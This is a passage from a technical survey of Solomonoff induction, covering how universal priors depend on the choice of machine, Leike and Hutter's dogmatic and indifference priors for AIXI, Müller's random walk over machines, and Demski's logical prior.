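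If a computable measure μ generates the data, then with probability 1 the predictions of every universal prior converge to those of μ, and therefore to one another. Solomonoff's proof, which Sterkenburg reconstructs, starts from the regret bound. The expected regret of each prediction, if μ is the true source, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Over all time, these expected regrets add up to at most −log₂ w(μ) bits.

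The next step replaces the divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p − √q)² over the possible next bits, where p is the bit's true probability and q its predicted probability. This distance is never larger than the divergence measured with natural logarithms, where one bit counts as 0.693, so its expected total over all predictions is finite. The total would be infinite if there were a positive probability that the predictions differed from the true probabilities by at least some fixed amount infinitely often.

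The total is at most 6.9 for Ann's 10-bit codeword and 76 for Bob's 110-bit codeword. Forecasts of 50% and 80% are about 0.1 apart on this scale, so the expected number of predictions at least this far off is at most about 69 for Ann and 760 for Bob. The argument doesn't determine when these predictions occur, and Bob's might all come at the start.

A related result doesn't assume a true source. According to Sterkenburg, any two universal priors each assign probability 1 to their predictions converging. But he finds it unclear what "probability 1" should mean for semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than 1. One could assign the missing probability to a symbol for the end of the data, but two predictors would then count as converging whenever the data ended, even if they had learned nothing before that.

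#### Convergence on every sequence

The forecasts of Carnap's priors, which Solomonoff hoped to improve on, do converge with one another on every sequence. After n bits of which n₁ were ones, such a prior predicts a 1 with probability (n₁ + kg)/(n + k), where g is an initial guess and k is the number of observations the guess is worth. With g = 1/2 and 7,000 ones in 10,000 bits, the forecast is 70.0% for k = 2 and 69.8% for k = 100. As n grows, the terms with k become negligible whatever the data. But these priors use only frequencies, so on the sequence 010101… their forecasts stay near 50% forever.

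Universal priors can learn the alternating pattern, but they don't have the same invariance. Sterkenburg proved that for every universal machine U₁, there is another universal machine U₂ and an infinite sequence on which the predictions from the two machines' priors don't converge.

His proof uses a sequence and a semimeasure ν that Hutter and Muchnik constructed in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*. The sequence is Martin-Löf random, which means that it passes every effective test for having come from a fair coin. Like any such sequence, it contains the pattern 01 infinitely often. Whenever the next two bits are 01, ν predicts the coming 0 with certainty. Sterkenburg starts with any universal prior ξ and mixes in ν with a fixed weight, for example:

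ξ′(x) = 1/2 ξ(x) + 1/2 ν(x).

This gives another universal prior. Because the sequence looks like coin tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis keeps at least a fixed share of the posterior weight in ξ, so ξ's forecasts stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. At each of the 01 positions, ν has given the string so far at least a quarter of the probability that a fair coin would, so ν also keeps a fixed share of the weight in ξ′. ν's certainty therefore raises the forecast for 0 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

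This result is compatible with the invariance theorem, which limits only the difference between the two priors' total losses. The prior ξ′ does better than ξ at the 01 positions and worse at others, so these differences in loss can cancel while the forecasts continue to differ. It is easy to mistake the theorem's bound for a guarantee that the forecasts converge. Sterkenburg wrote in 2016 that invariance makes two universal priors asymptotically equivalent, but he corrects this in his thesis. Only the two priors' average losses per bit are sure to converge with each other on every sequence.

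The exceptions don't matter to someone who believes the data come from a computable source, because they have probability zero. No computable sequence is an exception, since some computable source gives that sequence probability 1. The theorem matters to someone who wants universal priors to agree without any assumption about the source. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* leaves open whether some universal priors, perhaps ones with additional structure, predict correctly in the limit on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

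#### Agreement by a given time

Even where convergence holds, it concerns an unlimited future, while any actual reasoner has finite data. Let x be the data so far, and let b be whichever next bit we want to predict. We can define a machine V that starts by reading one bit of its input. If the bit is 0, V prints x and then prints b forever. If it is 1, V runs an ordinary universal machine U on the rest of the input.

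V is universal because it can run everything that U can. It gives x the probability 1/2 + 1/2 λ_U(x), and it gives x followed by b a probability of at least 1/2. The probability of b after x is therefore at least 1/(1 + λ_U(x)). If U gives x a probability of one in a thousand, V gives b a probability of at least 99.9% after x. But every program for U is only one bit longer on V, so the regret bounds on V are at most one bit worse than those on U.

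The effect of changing the universal machine depends on whether the machines or the data are fixed first. If two machines are fixed and the data keep growing, the difference in their loss per bit goes to zero. If the data are fixed first and one can still choose the machine, the ratio between the probabilities that different machines assign to the data can be anything, as Sterkenburg stresses in his 2026 chapter.

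Choosing V after seeing the data is cheating, but someone who happened to choose V beforehand would have made the same prediction without breaking any rule of the theory. Excluding V requires a further standard for what makes a machine reasonable. Neth objects to the convergence reply for a different reason, that computable approximations to the universal prior need not converge.

### From predicting to acting

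A predictor sees the next bit regardless of its forecast, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, so its prior affects which data it gets. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for this reason, there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, the ideal agent built on the universal prior.

At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now an environment, which assigns probabilities to observations and rewards given the agent's actions. The universal prior is constructed as before, except that the machine reads the agent's actions as well as the coin flips.

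A policy specifies an action for every possible history. Its value is the expected total of future rewards, discounted to keep the sum finite and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI follows a policy with the highest value under the universal prior.

#### The indifference prior

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and only the rewards in the first m steps count. Leike and Hutter build a new machine from an ordinary universal machine U. The new machine treats the first m bits of its input as a mask. It flips the agent's k-th action before passing it to U if the k-th bit of the mask is 1, and otherwise passes the action on unchanged. U runs on the rest of the input and produces the observations and rewards.

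With fair coin flips as input, each bit of the mask is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose m is 2 and the agent chooses 1 and then 0. The masks 00, 01, 10 and 11 turn these actions into 10, 11, 00 and 01, so U is equally likely to receive any of the four possible pairs. The same is true for every other choice of actions. The agent may be able to work out earlier bits of the mask from what it observes, but they don't help it predict the next bit, which is a separate coin flip.

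All policies therefore have the same value, so AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine is still universal, because a mask of m zeros makes it behave exactly like U.

Leike and Hutter consider the machine unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and a longer lifetime would require a different machine. They also note a similar problem in prediction, where the limit on the number of mistakes does not restrict the first m predictions if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits. For instance, Bob's limit of 110 mistakes allows 100 mistakes in a row at the start.

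#### The dogmatic prior

The second construction doesn't need a finite lifetime, and the damage is more specific. It starts with any computable policy π that we want AIXI to follow, however foolish, and a small positive number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments. Leike and Hutter define a new environment ν in two parts:

- As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like ξ.
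- After the first action that departs from π, ν gives reward 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

They then combine the two:

ξ′ = 1/2 ν + ε/2 ξ.

This mixture is still a universal prior, because every hypothesis in ξ keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows π, both ν and ξ assign the same probability to its observations and rewards, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. The posterior probability of ν is 1/(1 + ε), and that of ξ is ε/(1 + ε).

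If the agent keeps following π, ν and ξ predict the same rewards, so the value is the one ξ assigns to π. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Whenever ξ assigns π a value above ε, π's next action is therefore the only optimal one.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent faces two levers. The left lever gives an average reward of 0.1 and the right lever 0.9. The policy π always pulls the left lever. AIXI assigns about 99% probability to the hypothesis that pulling the right lever leads to hell, so it values that action at less than 0.01. It will pull the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and it may never observe the right lever's reward.

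Two universal machines can be close by the standard of the invariance theorem and still produce agents that behave completely differently. Leike and Hutter calculate that a prefix of only about −log₂ ε bits makes the dogmatic machine imitate the ordinary one, which is roughly seven bits when ε is 0.01. In prediction, a seven-bit prefix adds at most seven bits of loss. The prefix in the other direction has to describe U, π and ε, but π adds little to its length when the policy is as simple as always pulling the left lever.

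*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third example, the Gödel prior. It prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

#### Why the agent never corrects its belief

The dogmatic prior resembles the grue case in that two hypotheses agree about everything observed so far, so the evidence doesn't change their relative weights. But the predictor sees the eleventh emerald whatever color it expected, and that observation refutes one of the hypotheses. AIXI would have to pull the right lever to refute ν, and it avoids doing so because of the probability it gives to ν.

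While AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. In the example, it will learn very accurately how much reward the left lever gives. The convergence theorem doesn't cover the value of actions AIXI never takes.

The agent makes no mistake given its prior. It expects to lose a lot of reward by trying the right lever, and a Bayesian agent explores only when it expects the information to be worth the lost reward. Discounting makes this worse, because the agent has to start collecting rewards before it knows much about its environment and so relies heavily on the prior.

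The same can happen when the task is sequence prediction. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise, and π is a policy that gets only every third bit right. Since π still earns 1/3 on average, a prior dogmatic about π can keep AIXI at that level, although random guessing would earn 1/2. AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward, because the possibility of hell in later rounds then doesn't affect its choices.

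The result covers Bayesian agents whose hypotheses include environments that react to the agent's actions and whose weights can be arbitrary. Leike and Hutter mention one notable exception, the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with an effective horizon that grows without limit. In an ergodic process, the agent can always return to any state it has left, so it can't get permanently trapped in a bad one. In this class, the Bayesian agent's policy becomes optimal in the long run.

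### What remains of AIXI's optimality

One of Hutter's optimality results for AIXI is that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, including one that always does nothing. Suppose a rival did at least as well as some policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. We can define an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent chooses as π does and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption.

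The choice of universal machine also affects the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a policy by its value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine as the measure. But some computable policies score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and AIXI scores nearly as low if its prior is dogmatic about such a policy. Also, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some universal machine defines a measure that gives that policy close to the maximum score.

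One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. In some environment, AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. A universal prior can give this environment a weight of 0.999. With that prior, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter conclude that no nontrivial, machine-independent optimality result for AIXI remains. They still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to the choice of machine. Their examples show that universality alone, though enough for the regret bound, doesn't exclude bad machines. The examples don't show that a typical universal machine is bad. Leike and Hutter describe the choices as unlucky or adversarial, and say that both machines should count as unnatural.

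Adding exploration makes an agent less dependent on its prior. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore described in 2013, sometimes explores when a purely Bayesian agent would not. Whichever universal machine defines its prior, the average gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. Value here means what the agent can still achieve from its current position, so an agent can meet the standard by entering a trap where every policy gets almost no reward. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

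## Attempts to remove the dependence on the machine

If universality alone does not exclude bad machines, theorists must either find a way to tell good machines from bad ones or avoid having to choose. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) ranks the formal identification of natural universal machines as the most important problem on its list, and probably the hardest. Researchers have tried using the machines to rank one another, averaging over them, picking a very small one, adding background knowledge to the data, and limiting claims to those that hold for every machine.

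### A random walk among machines

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts with an example in which one machine is clearly worse than another. The example uses a string s produced by a million coin tosses. A plain universal machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no short program for s, so on random input it prints s with probability about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its first input bit is 0 and otherwise runs U_nice on the rest of the input. U_bad is also universal, but it prints s with probability about one half.

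U_bad needs one extra bit to emulate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million to emulate U_bad, because the prefix has to contain s. Müller suggested that unnatural machines might be hard to emulate in general. If so, how easily other machines can emulate a given machine would determine how much weight it deserves.

He turns this into a random walk over machines. After a machine reads one bit, it behaves on the remaining input like some machine, usually a different one. For example, U_bad becomes U_nice after reading a 1. The walk starts at any universal machine, and a fair coin chooses each bit. At least one of the two bits always leads to another universal machine, and if only one does, the walk takes it.

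The hope is that in the long run the walk spends a fixed share μ(U) of its time at each machine U, wherever it started. Mathematicians call such shares a stationary distribution. They have to satisfy

μ(U) = sum of μ(V) × P(V → U) over all universal machines V,

where P(V → U) is the probability that the walk goes from V to U in one step. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two machines. The nice one turns into the bad one with probability 1/1024, and the bad one turns into the nice one with probability 1/2. The shares are stable when μ(nice) × 1/1024 = μ(bad) × 1/2, so the nice machine gets 512 times the weight of the bad one. Averaging all machines' probabilities for a string with weights like these would give a probability that doesn't depend on any one machine.

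#### Why the walk doesn't settle down

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. His proof constructs a path that the walk may never leave. A machine M₁ cuts its input into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … bits. If it finds a block of all zeros, it runs a universal machine U on the rest of the input. Otherwise it prints a 1 for each complete block. M₁ becomes M₂ after one block that isn't all zeros, M₃ after two such blocks, and so on. These machines are all universal, since a block of zeros turns any of them into U. They are all different, since each prints a different number of ones when it gets no further input.

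From Mᵢ, the walk goes to U only if i tosses in a row come up 0, which has probability 2^−i. Otherwise it reaches Mᵢ₊₁. The probability that a walk starting at M₁ stays on the path forever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

So the walk has at least a 28% chance of never returning to M₁. Since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, a standard result about such walks implies that its long-run share of time at every machine is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus, because each machine on the path mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself. The machines on the path are contrived, but each is easy to reach from the one before, so contrived machines are not always hard to emulate.

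His second proof is more general. It applies a computable renaming of strings, such as swapping all zeros and ones, to the output of every machine. If one machine emulates another through some input, its renamed version emulates the other's renamed version through the same input. The walk therefore keeps the same structure, so a stationary distribution would have to give each string the same probability as its renamed version. But renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many strings, like the tickets in de Finetti's lottery, can't all have the same positive probability.

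#### What survives for smaller classes

Some restricted classes of machines do have a stationary distribution. For example, Müller chooses a suitable universal machine U and a reset word, such as 101, and modifies every machine so that it restarts as U whenever 101 appears in the input. Wherever the walk is, the next three bits are 101 with probability at least 1/8, so the walk keeps returning to the modified U, which gets at least 1/8 of the total weight.

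The resulting string probabilities don't depend on where the walk starts, and they remove some of the bias of individual machines. If a class with a stationary distribution contains, for each machine, another that prints the same output with its bits inverted, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability. But the example still requires choosing U and the reset word. Applying any computable renaming to the outputs of a class with a stationary distribution also gives a class that has one, so there can't be a unique natural class.

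Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence must also fail, because strings usually describe something, and there are many ways to describe it. A physicist encoding the state of a gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. Any two such encodings differ by a computable renaming, and the same state can have a different complexity under each.

This goes further than his theorems, which are about the random walk. The argument is convincing against any method that treats all computable renamings alike, because every such method faces the lottery problem. Such a method also couldn't favour green over grue, since the machine G that inverts every bit after the tenth is a renamed ordinary machine. But the argument doesn't rule out a good reason to prefer one encoding. Rathmanner and Hutter note that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing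 an encoding scheme for machines. They think it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is, but they admit that the core problem remains.

### Averaging over machines

One could also skip the walk and average the universal priors directly. There are infinitely many universal machines, so their weights can't all be equal, and the average needs a hyperprior. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives each universal machine Uᵢ a weight H(Uᵢ) and defines

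P_H(x) = H(U₁)λ_U₁(x) + H(U₂)λ_U₂(x) + …

No algorithm can decide in general whether a machine is universal, so nobody can list the universal machines and nothing else. Young's Theorem 3.1 shows that including other machines on the list doesn't change which priors its mixtures produce. The theorem states that, for any list of semicomputable semimeasures that includes all the universal priors, the mixtures of the whole list with positive semicomputable weights are exactly the ordinary universal priors.

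Every such mixture c is a universal prior. Any universal prior ξ on the list is a weighted sum of all the semicomputable hypotheses. If c gives ξ a weight of 0.1 and ξ gives some hypothesis a weight of 0.02, then c gives that hypothesis a weight of at least 0.002. So every hypothesis has a positive weight in c, and by the result of Wood and colleagues, c is the universal prior of some machine.

For the other direction, start with any universal prior ξ and any mixture c of the list. Since c is a semicomputable semimeasure, it is one of the hypotheses in ξ. Suppose it has a weight of 0.04 there. Lower this weight to 0.02, then divide all the weights by 0.98, and call the resulting prior ξ′. This gives

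ξ = 0.98 ξ′ + 0.02 c.

Every hypothesis still has a positive weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is a universal prior and therefore on the list. The other 0.02 is spread over the whole list, because c is a mixture of everything on it. So ξ is also a mixture of the whole list, with at least 98% of the weight on ξ′. The proof doesn't provide a way to find ξ′ on the list.

Averaging doesn't help because, by this second direction, the grue machine's prior exactly equals some average over all universal machines. Anyone who objects to this average has to object to its weights, and then needs a reason for choosing others. Young acknowledges that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff induction depends on the machine. He also regards the theorem as a partial answer to the question about natural machines. If some subclass has better properties, it can't allow arbitrary weights on the universal machines,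 because these always give back the full class.

#### Regret over a dataset

Young mainly wanted to model learning from a dataset of separate sequences. An ordinary universal prior can use such a dataset only if someone joins the sequences into one long string, and their order could add information that wasn't in the data. With a hyperprior, one multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine gives to each sequence in the dataset. The updated weights determine the prediction for the next sequence.

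Suppose a machine U_μ generated the dataset X. By the same argument as for an ordinary mixture,

regret on X ≤ −log₂ H(U_μ).

The bound doesn't depend on how many sequences X contains. For example, if H(U_μ) is 2⁻²⁰, the total regret is at most 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per sequence for a thousand sequences. With a different hyperprior, H(U_μ) could be 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and the bound for the same dataset would be 2,000 bits, or 2 bits per sequence.

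The bound also requires U_μ to have a weight of its own, which it doesn't have if the generator isn't universal and the hyperprior covers only universal machines. Young proposes using 2^−ℓ(p) H(U) instead, where p is a prefix that makes some universal machine U imitate the generator. This gives a weaker guarantee because the machine restarts with each new sequence, so the coin flips have to produce p every time. With a ten-bit prefix and a thousand sequences, the guarantee from U allows 10,000 bits of regret for the prefix instead of 10. The average regret per sequence can still go to zero, because some universal machines behave almost exactly like the generator, but the total may be unbounded. Including all machines in the hyperprior solves this problem, and by Theorem 3.1 it doesn't change the class of priors over single sequences.

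### Choosing a small machine

Another approach is to choose a machine too small to contain a string like s. One candidate is John Tromp's language, binary lambda calculus. In the lambda calculus, every expression is a variable, a function definition, or the application of one expression to another. In Tromp's code, 00 marks a function definition and 01 marks an application. A variable is a row of ones followed by a zero, and the number of ones shows which of the surrounding definitions it belongs to. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010.

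According to *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT*, Tromp was responding to Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, who had called the lambda calculus beautifully elegant but too slow to use. Tromp answered that it was slow only because of particular choices, such as writing numbers in unary, and proposed his language for studying the theory with actual programs.

A machine's size depends on how we measure it. Every machine, including U_bad, has size zero if we measure the length of the prefix it needs to emulate itself. If we use the prefix another machine needs to emulate it, the size depends on the other machine. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. They point out that no such agreement exists, and that looking for the most natural reference machine would be circular. Leike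 and Hutter also consider requiring that the machine and the reference machine can each emulate the other with a short prefix, but conclude that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

Counting symbols involves a choice as well. In Tromp's code, a variable takes more bits if its definition is further out, but one could measure size in other ways. Gittenberger and Gołębiewski (2015), in *On the number of lambda terms with prescribed size*, generalise his notion of size and find that how fast the number of terms grows with size depends on the notion used.

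Chaitin's own work shows how much the choice of machine can matter. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, he writes that any universal machine will do, and then picks one programmed in a version of LISP that he invented. The book version of *The Limits of Mathematics* shows that an n-bit string has a complexity of at most 2n + 469 on such a machine. In the third version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, the bound is 2n + 140. The program that proves the bound does the same thing in both versions, but the third version writes it in a more compact notation. Neither notation looks designed to favor particular strings, but the guaranteed minimum probability of a string is 2³²⁹ times higher with the more compact one.

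Being small also doesn't stop a machine from being biased. Rathmanner and Hutter think that the assembly language of a suitable processor would be fairly unbiased. If a programmer designs a language in which a short name stands for a long random string, a program compiled from it into assembly still has to contain the whole string. Limiting the size of the interpreter keeps people from hiding a lot of information in the machine, so it rules out U_bad, whose interpreter needs a million bits. It doesn't rule out the grue machine, which needs only a short interpreter, or the dogmatic machine if the policy it enforces is simple.

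The choice of reference machine matters even to someone who only wants a working system and has no pragmatic priors to build in. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013) reports that an arbitrary reference machine can fail in practice to find intuitively simple regularities, and that people usually choose the details of the language on very loose grounds. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* makes the more moderate proposal of defining several classes of universal machines by desirable properties and showing that some machine belongs to all of them. This could rule out many machines, but someone would still have to defend the choice of properties.

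### Putting background knowledge before the data

Rathmanner and Hutter think the choice of machine matters much less for a reasoner who already knows a lot. They propose putting the background knowledge, written as a string y, before the new data x, so that the task is to continue yx. In the extreme case, y could contain all of science. One could also give y to the machine as an extra input and measure the complexity of each hypothesis relative to y. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent in theory.

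This can help a lot when the background is relevant. In the earlier example, Ann needed 8 correctly predicted bits, and Bob 108, before they found a hypothesis as likely as a fair coin. If y already contains 200 such bits, Bob favours the hypothesis by 2⁹² to one before he sees any of x. Ann favours it by 2¹⁹² to one, but both are practically certain of it.

Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on future errors that depends on how hard it is to describe the true source once the past data are known. Suppose the data are one image repeated forever, and the shortest description of the image takes about a million bits. At the start, the bound allows about a million errors. After one complete copy, the only thing left to describe is that the image repeats, so the bound on further errors is very small.

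They conclude that the choice of machine hardly affects predictions if y is long enough. This is too strong unless the machines are restricted in some way. Suppose yx is a million bits long, and take a version of the grue machine that starts inverting after the millionth bit. If the ordinary machine gives a 99% probability that the next bit is 1, this one gives 1%, even though y contains all of science. The grue machine doesn't have to contain y, because it only needs the position of the change, which takes about twenty bits plus a short marker for where the number ends.

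The proposal does not help a reasoner with no background knowledge, because y is then empty and the data are short, which is when the choice of machine matters most. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that a reasoner needs some objective prior before any observations, because it has no information yet from which to build a subjective one.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that experience of how well a prior has worked can't be its ultimate justification. They consider functions that map each integer from 0 to 18 to an integer in the same range. Suppose we know that a function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. These observations fit 19¹⁶ functions, and each of the 19 possible values at 0 occurs in exactly 19¹⁵ of them. Under a uniform prior over functions, the observations therefore provide no information about the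 value at 0, even though we might naturally guess that the function returns every number unchanged and so gives 0.

Suppose the reasoner has solved many such problems completely and wants to use them to predict the next function. The same count applies to whole functions as to single values, so each possible next function occurs equally often among the sequences of functions that fit the past. The reasoner can learn from past problems which functions to expect only if it already gives unequal weights to sequences of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about natural selection. If each creature in a population computes a random function and dies when it gives a wrong answer, the survivors do no better than chance on the next question.

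They propose defining simplicity relative to the information a reasoner already has access to, which they call its information vantage point. For example, "Text of Hamlet" is enough to describe the play to someone who has memorised it. They give the universal machine access to all this information and weight hypotheses by the length of their programs on it. Another predictor can then do better only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data. This gives a reason to use the machine that fits one's situation, but reasoners no longer all have to start from the same prior. It also leaves open whether the way someone came to have a prior can justify it, which is the subject of Hanson's pre-priors.

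### Claims that hold on every machine

One can avoid choosing a machine by asserting only what is true on all of them. Algorithmic information theorists usually do this by stating their results up to a constant. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) discuss "algorithmic idealism", a theory that relies heavily on this practice. Müller defends the theory, which holds that the fundamental things are the states of observers, while McQueen believes in an external physical world. In the theory, a string x describes everything about an observer at one moment, and the observer's next state adds a bit to x. The chance of each bit comes from a universal prior, normalised so that the chances of 0 and 1 sum to one.

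These chances are supposed to be objective, so it would be a problem if they depended on an arbitrary choice of machine. Müller therefore counts a statement as a claim of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine, provided the machine stays fixed as more bits arrive. The following table applies his rule to some examples.

| Statement | Does it hold on every universal machine? |
|---|---|
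| As a run of ones grows, the probability of another 1 approaches 100%. | Yes |
| After 1,000 ones, the probability of another 1 is at least 99%. | No |
| If a computable source generates the data, the forecasts approach its probabilities. | Yes, with probability 1 |
| Continuation A is more probable than continuation B after a given string. | Not in general |

If one continuation is much more probable than another on one machine, it can remain more probable after a change of machine. By the invariance theorem, switching from machine U to machine V changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of at most 2^(c+d), where c and d are the lengths of the prefixes that let each machine imitate the other. If both prefixes are 50 bits long and continuation A is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as B on U, A is still at least 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable on V. If A is only 2⁶⁰ times as probable on U, B may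 be more probable on V.

The claim that an observer may come to find what looks like an external world also survives a change of machine. For any computable world W that contains a description of the observer, the observer's chances have a positive probability of approaching those that W predicts. McQueen and Müller give a lower bound of 2^−K for this probability, where K is the length of the shortest program that simulates what happens to the observer in W. Changing the machine can change this bound, but only by a constant factor that is the same for all worlds.

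Müller also applies the theory to Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance out of random matter, with false memories. Some cosmological models predict far more of them than ordinary observers, which seems to imply that we are probably Boltzmann brains. Müller answers that, however many Boltzmann brains exist, an observer is much more likely to experience an orderly continuation than sudden disintegration, because the orderly continuation is easier to compress.

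Müller considers, for example, the next hundred bits that an observer learns. More compressible futures are more probable on every machine only when the observer's string is long enough, and the required length depends on the machine. For any particular string, there is a universal machine that makes disintegration the likely next experience. Müller compares the length requirement to perturbation theory in physics, where some parameter has to be small but nobody defines exactly how small. The comparison is reasonable as a description of scientific practice, but physicists can measure the parameter and check their predictions against experiments, while Müller intends his theory partly for cases that no outside observer could verify, such as what to expect after being copied into a computer simulation.

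He acknowledges that the theory doesn't quite give concrete numbers. He advises someone in such a situation to pick a universal prior, ideally long beforehand, and update it on everything learned since.

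## Drawing a theory sentence by sentence

A universal prior is meant for a reasoner who doesn't know what data will come next. A reasoner can also have all the relevant information and not know what follows from it. In an example Demski takes from the philosopher Haim Gaifman, the mathematician Marin Mersenne wrongly believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. His other beliefs about multiplication already implied that it wasn't, but he hadn't done the calculation.

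In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then P(B) must be at least P(A), so anyone who is certain of some axioms must immediately be certain of all their theorems, however long the proofs are. This is the problem of logical omniscience, which, according to Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, affects almost all formal theories of intelligence.

The universal prior can be applied to logical sentences by numbering them and using bit n to record whether sentence n is true, but this has two problems. First, the prior doesn't connect the bit for a sentence with the bit for its negation, so after learning that A is true, the reasoner would still give not-A some probability. Second, the programs behind the prior print their bits in order, while the consequences of a set of axioms can't in general be listed in order. A proof of sentence 5 may turn up long after a proof of sentence 5,000,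 and if sentence 5 has no proof, the search for one never ends.

Demski's alternative builds a random theory:

1. Draw a sentence at random from a fixed distribution G that gives every sentence a positive weight.
2. If it contradicts the sentences kept so far, throw it away. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that it ends up in the theory. G is the pre-prior. Demski suggests a simple random grammar for G, which tends to give longer sentences less weight. Hahn, in workshop notes on such priors, makes a sentence's weight proportional to 2^(−length).

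Demski proves that the result obeys the laws of probability. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent theory, so the process never discards it, and because its weight is positive, the process eventually draws it with probability 1. A refutable sentence has probability 0. An independent sentence, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, enters some random theories, and its negation enters the rest.

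So the finished prior is logically omniscient too. Any help for someone in Mersenne's position has to come from the approximations to it.

### What it means to be drawn first

Suppose an urn contains eight balls, four marked A, two marked not-A, one marked B and one marked not-B. We draw balls with replacement, so the weights stay at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A enters the theory if we draw an A ball before a not-A ball, which has probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. Similarly, B enters with probability (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. Both probabilities differ from the pre-prior weights, which are 1/2 for A and 1/8 for B. As long as A and B are logically independent, the probability of each depends only on the ratio of its weight to its negation's weight.

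Now let the first sentence drawn be "if A then B", and continue with the same eight balls. There are four possibilities for the next ball:

- A (probability 1/2): B has to be true as well.
- Not-A (1/4): B is still undecided, with probability 1/2.
- B (1/8): A is still undecided, with probability 2/3.
- Not-B (1/8): A has to be false.

The probability of A is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 × 2/3 = 7/12, and the probability of B is 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 = 3/4. The effect is weaker if we instead put "if A then B" into the urn as a ninth ball, because it may come up early, late, or too late to be kept.

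| Urn | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight balls | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Ninth ball, "if A then B", added | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| "If A then B" drawn first | 58.3% | 75.0% |

Once a sentence connects A and B, their probabilities depend on which of them the process tends to settle first. Suppose we change the weights to 1/6 for A, 1/12 for not-A and 3/8 each for B and not-B. Without the connecting sentence, the priors for A and B are still 2/3 and 1/2. But if "if A then B" comes first, A gets 5/12 instead of the 7/12 it got under the earlier weights, and B gets 7/12 instead of 3/4. So two pre-priors can give A and B the same priors but different probabilities once the same connecting sentence is added.

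The order of the draws can also break a symmetry. Suppose the theory starts with the sentence "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and each of the three has the same weight as its negation. If a and its negation are much heavier than the rest, the process almost always draws one of them first, so a gets a probability of about 1/2, and b and c get about 1/4 each. If all six weights were equal, a, b and c would each get 1/3. When weights fall with length, the sentence with the shortest formula is favoured.

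### Approximating the prior

Demski gives a program that approximates his process, which can't be run exactly because no program can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, the program draws sentences until it has A or not-A, and after each draw it spends a limited time t looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, it removes the latest sentence. It counts how often it ends with A, increases t, and starts again. Demski proves that the proportion of runs ending with A converges to the prior probability of A, because the program finds any contradiction once t is large enough.

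The program can't compute how close its estimates are to the probabilities they approximate. The same is true of the universal prior, but there the estimates never fall. Here some of them must. The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, so if the estimates of both never fell, a program could compute each probability to any precision. If the theory starts from the axioms of arithmetic, a program could then separate all the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible.

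At any finite t, if a theorem's proof is too long to find, the program treats the theorem like an open question. Demski thinks the estimate for a general claim would tend to rise as the program finds more true instances, roughly as people come to believe a conjecture. But he says this can't be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

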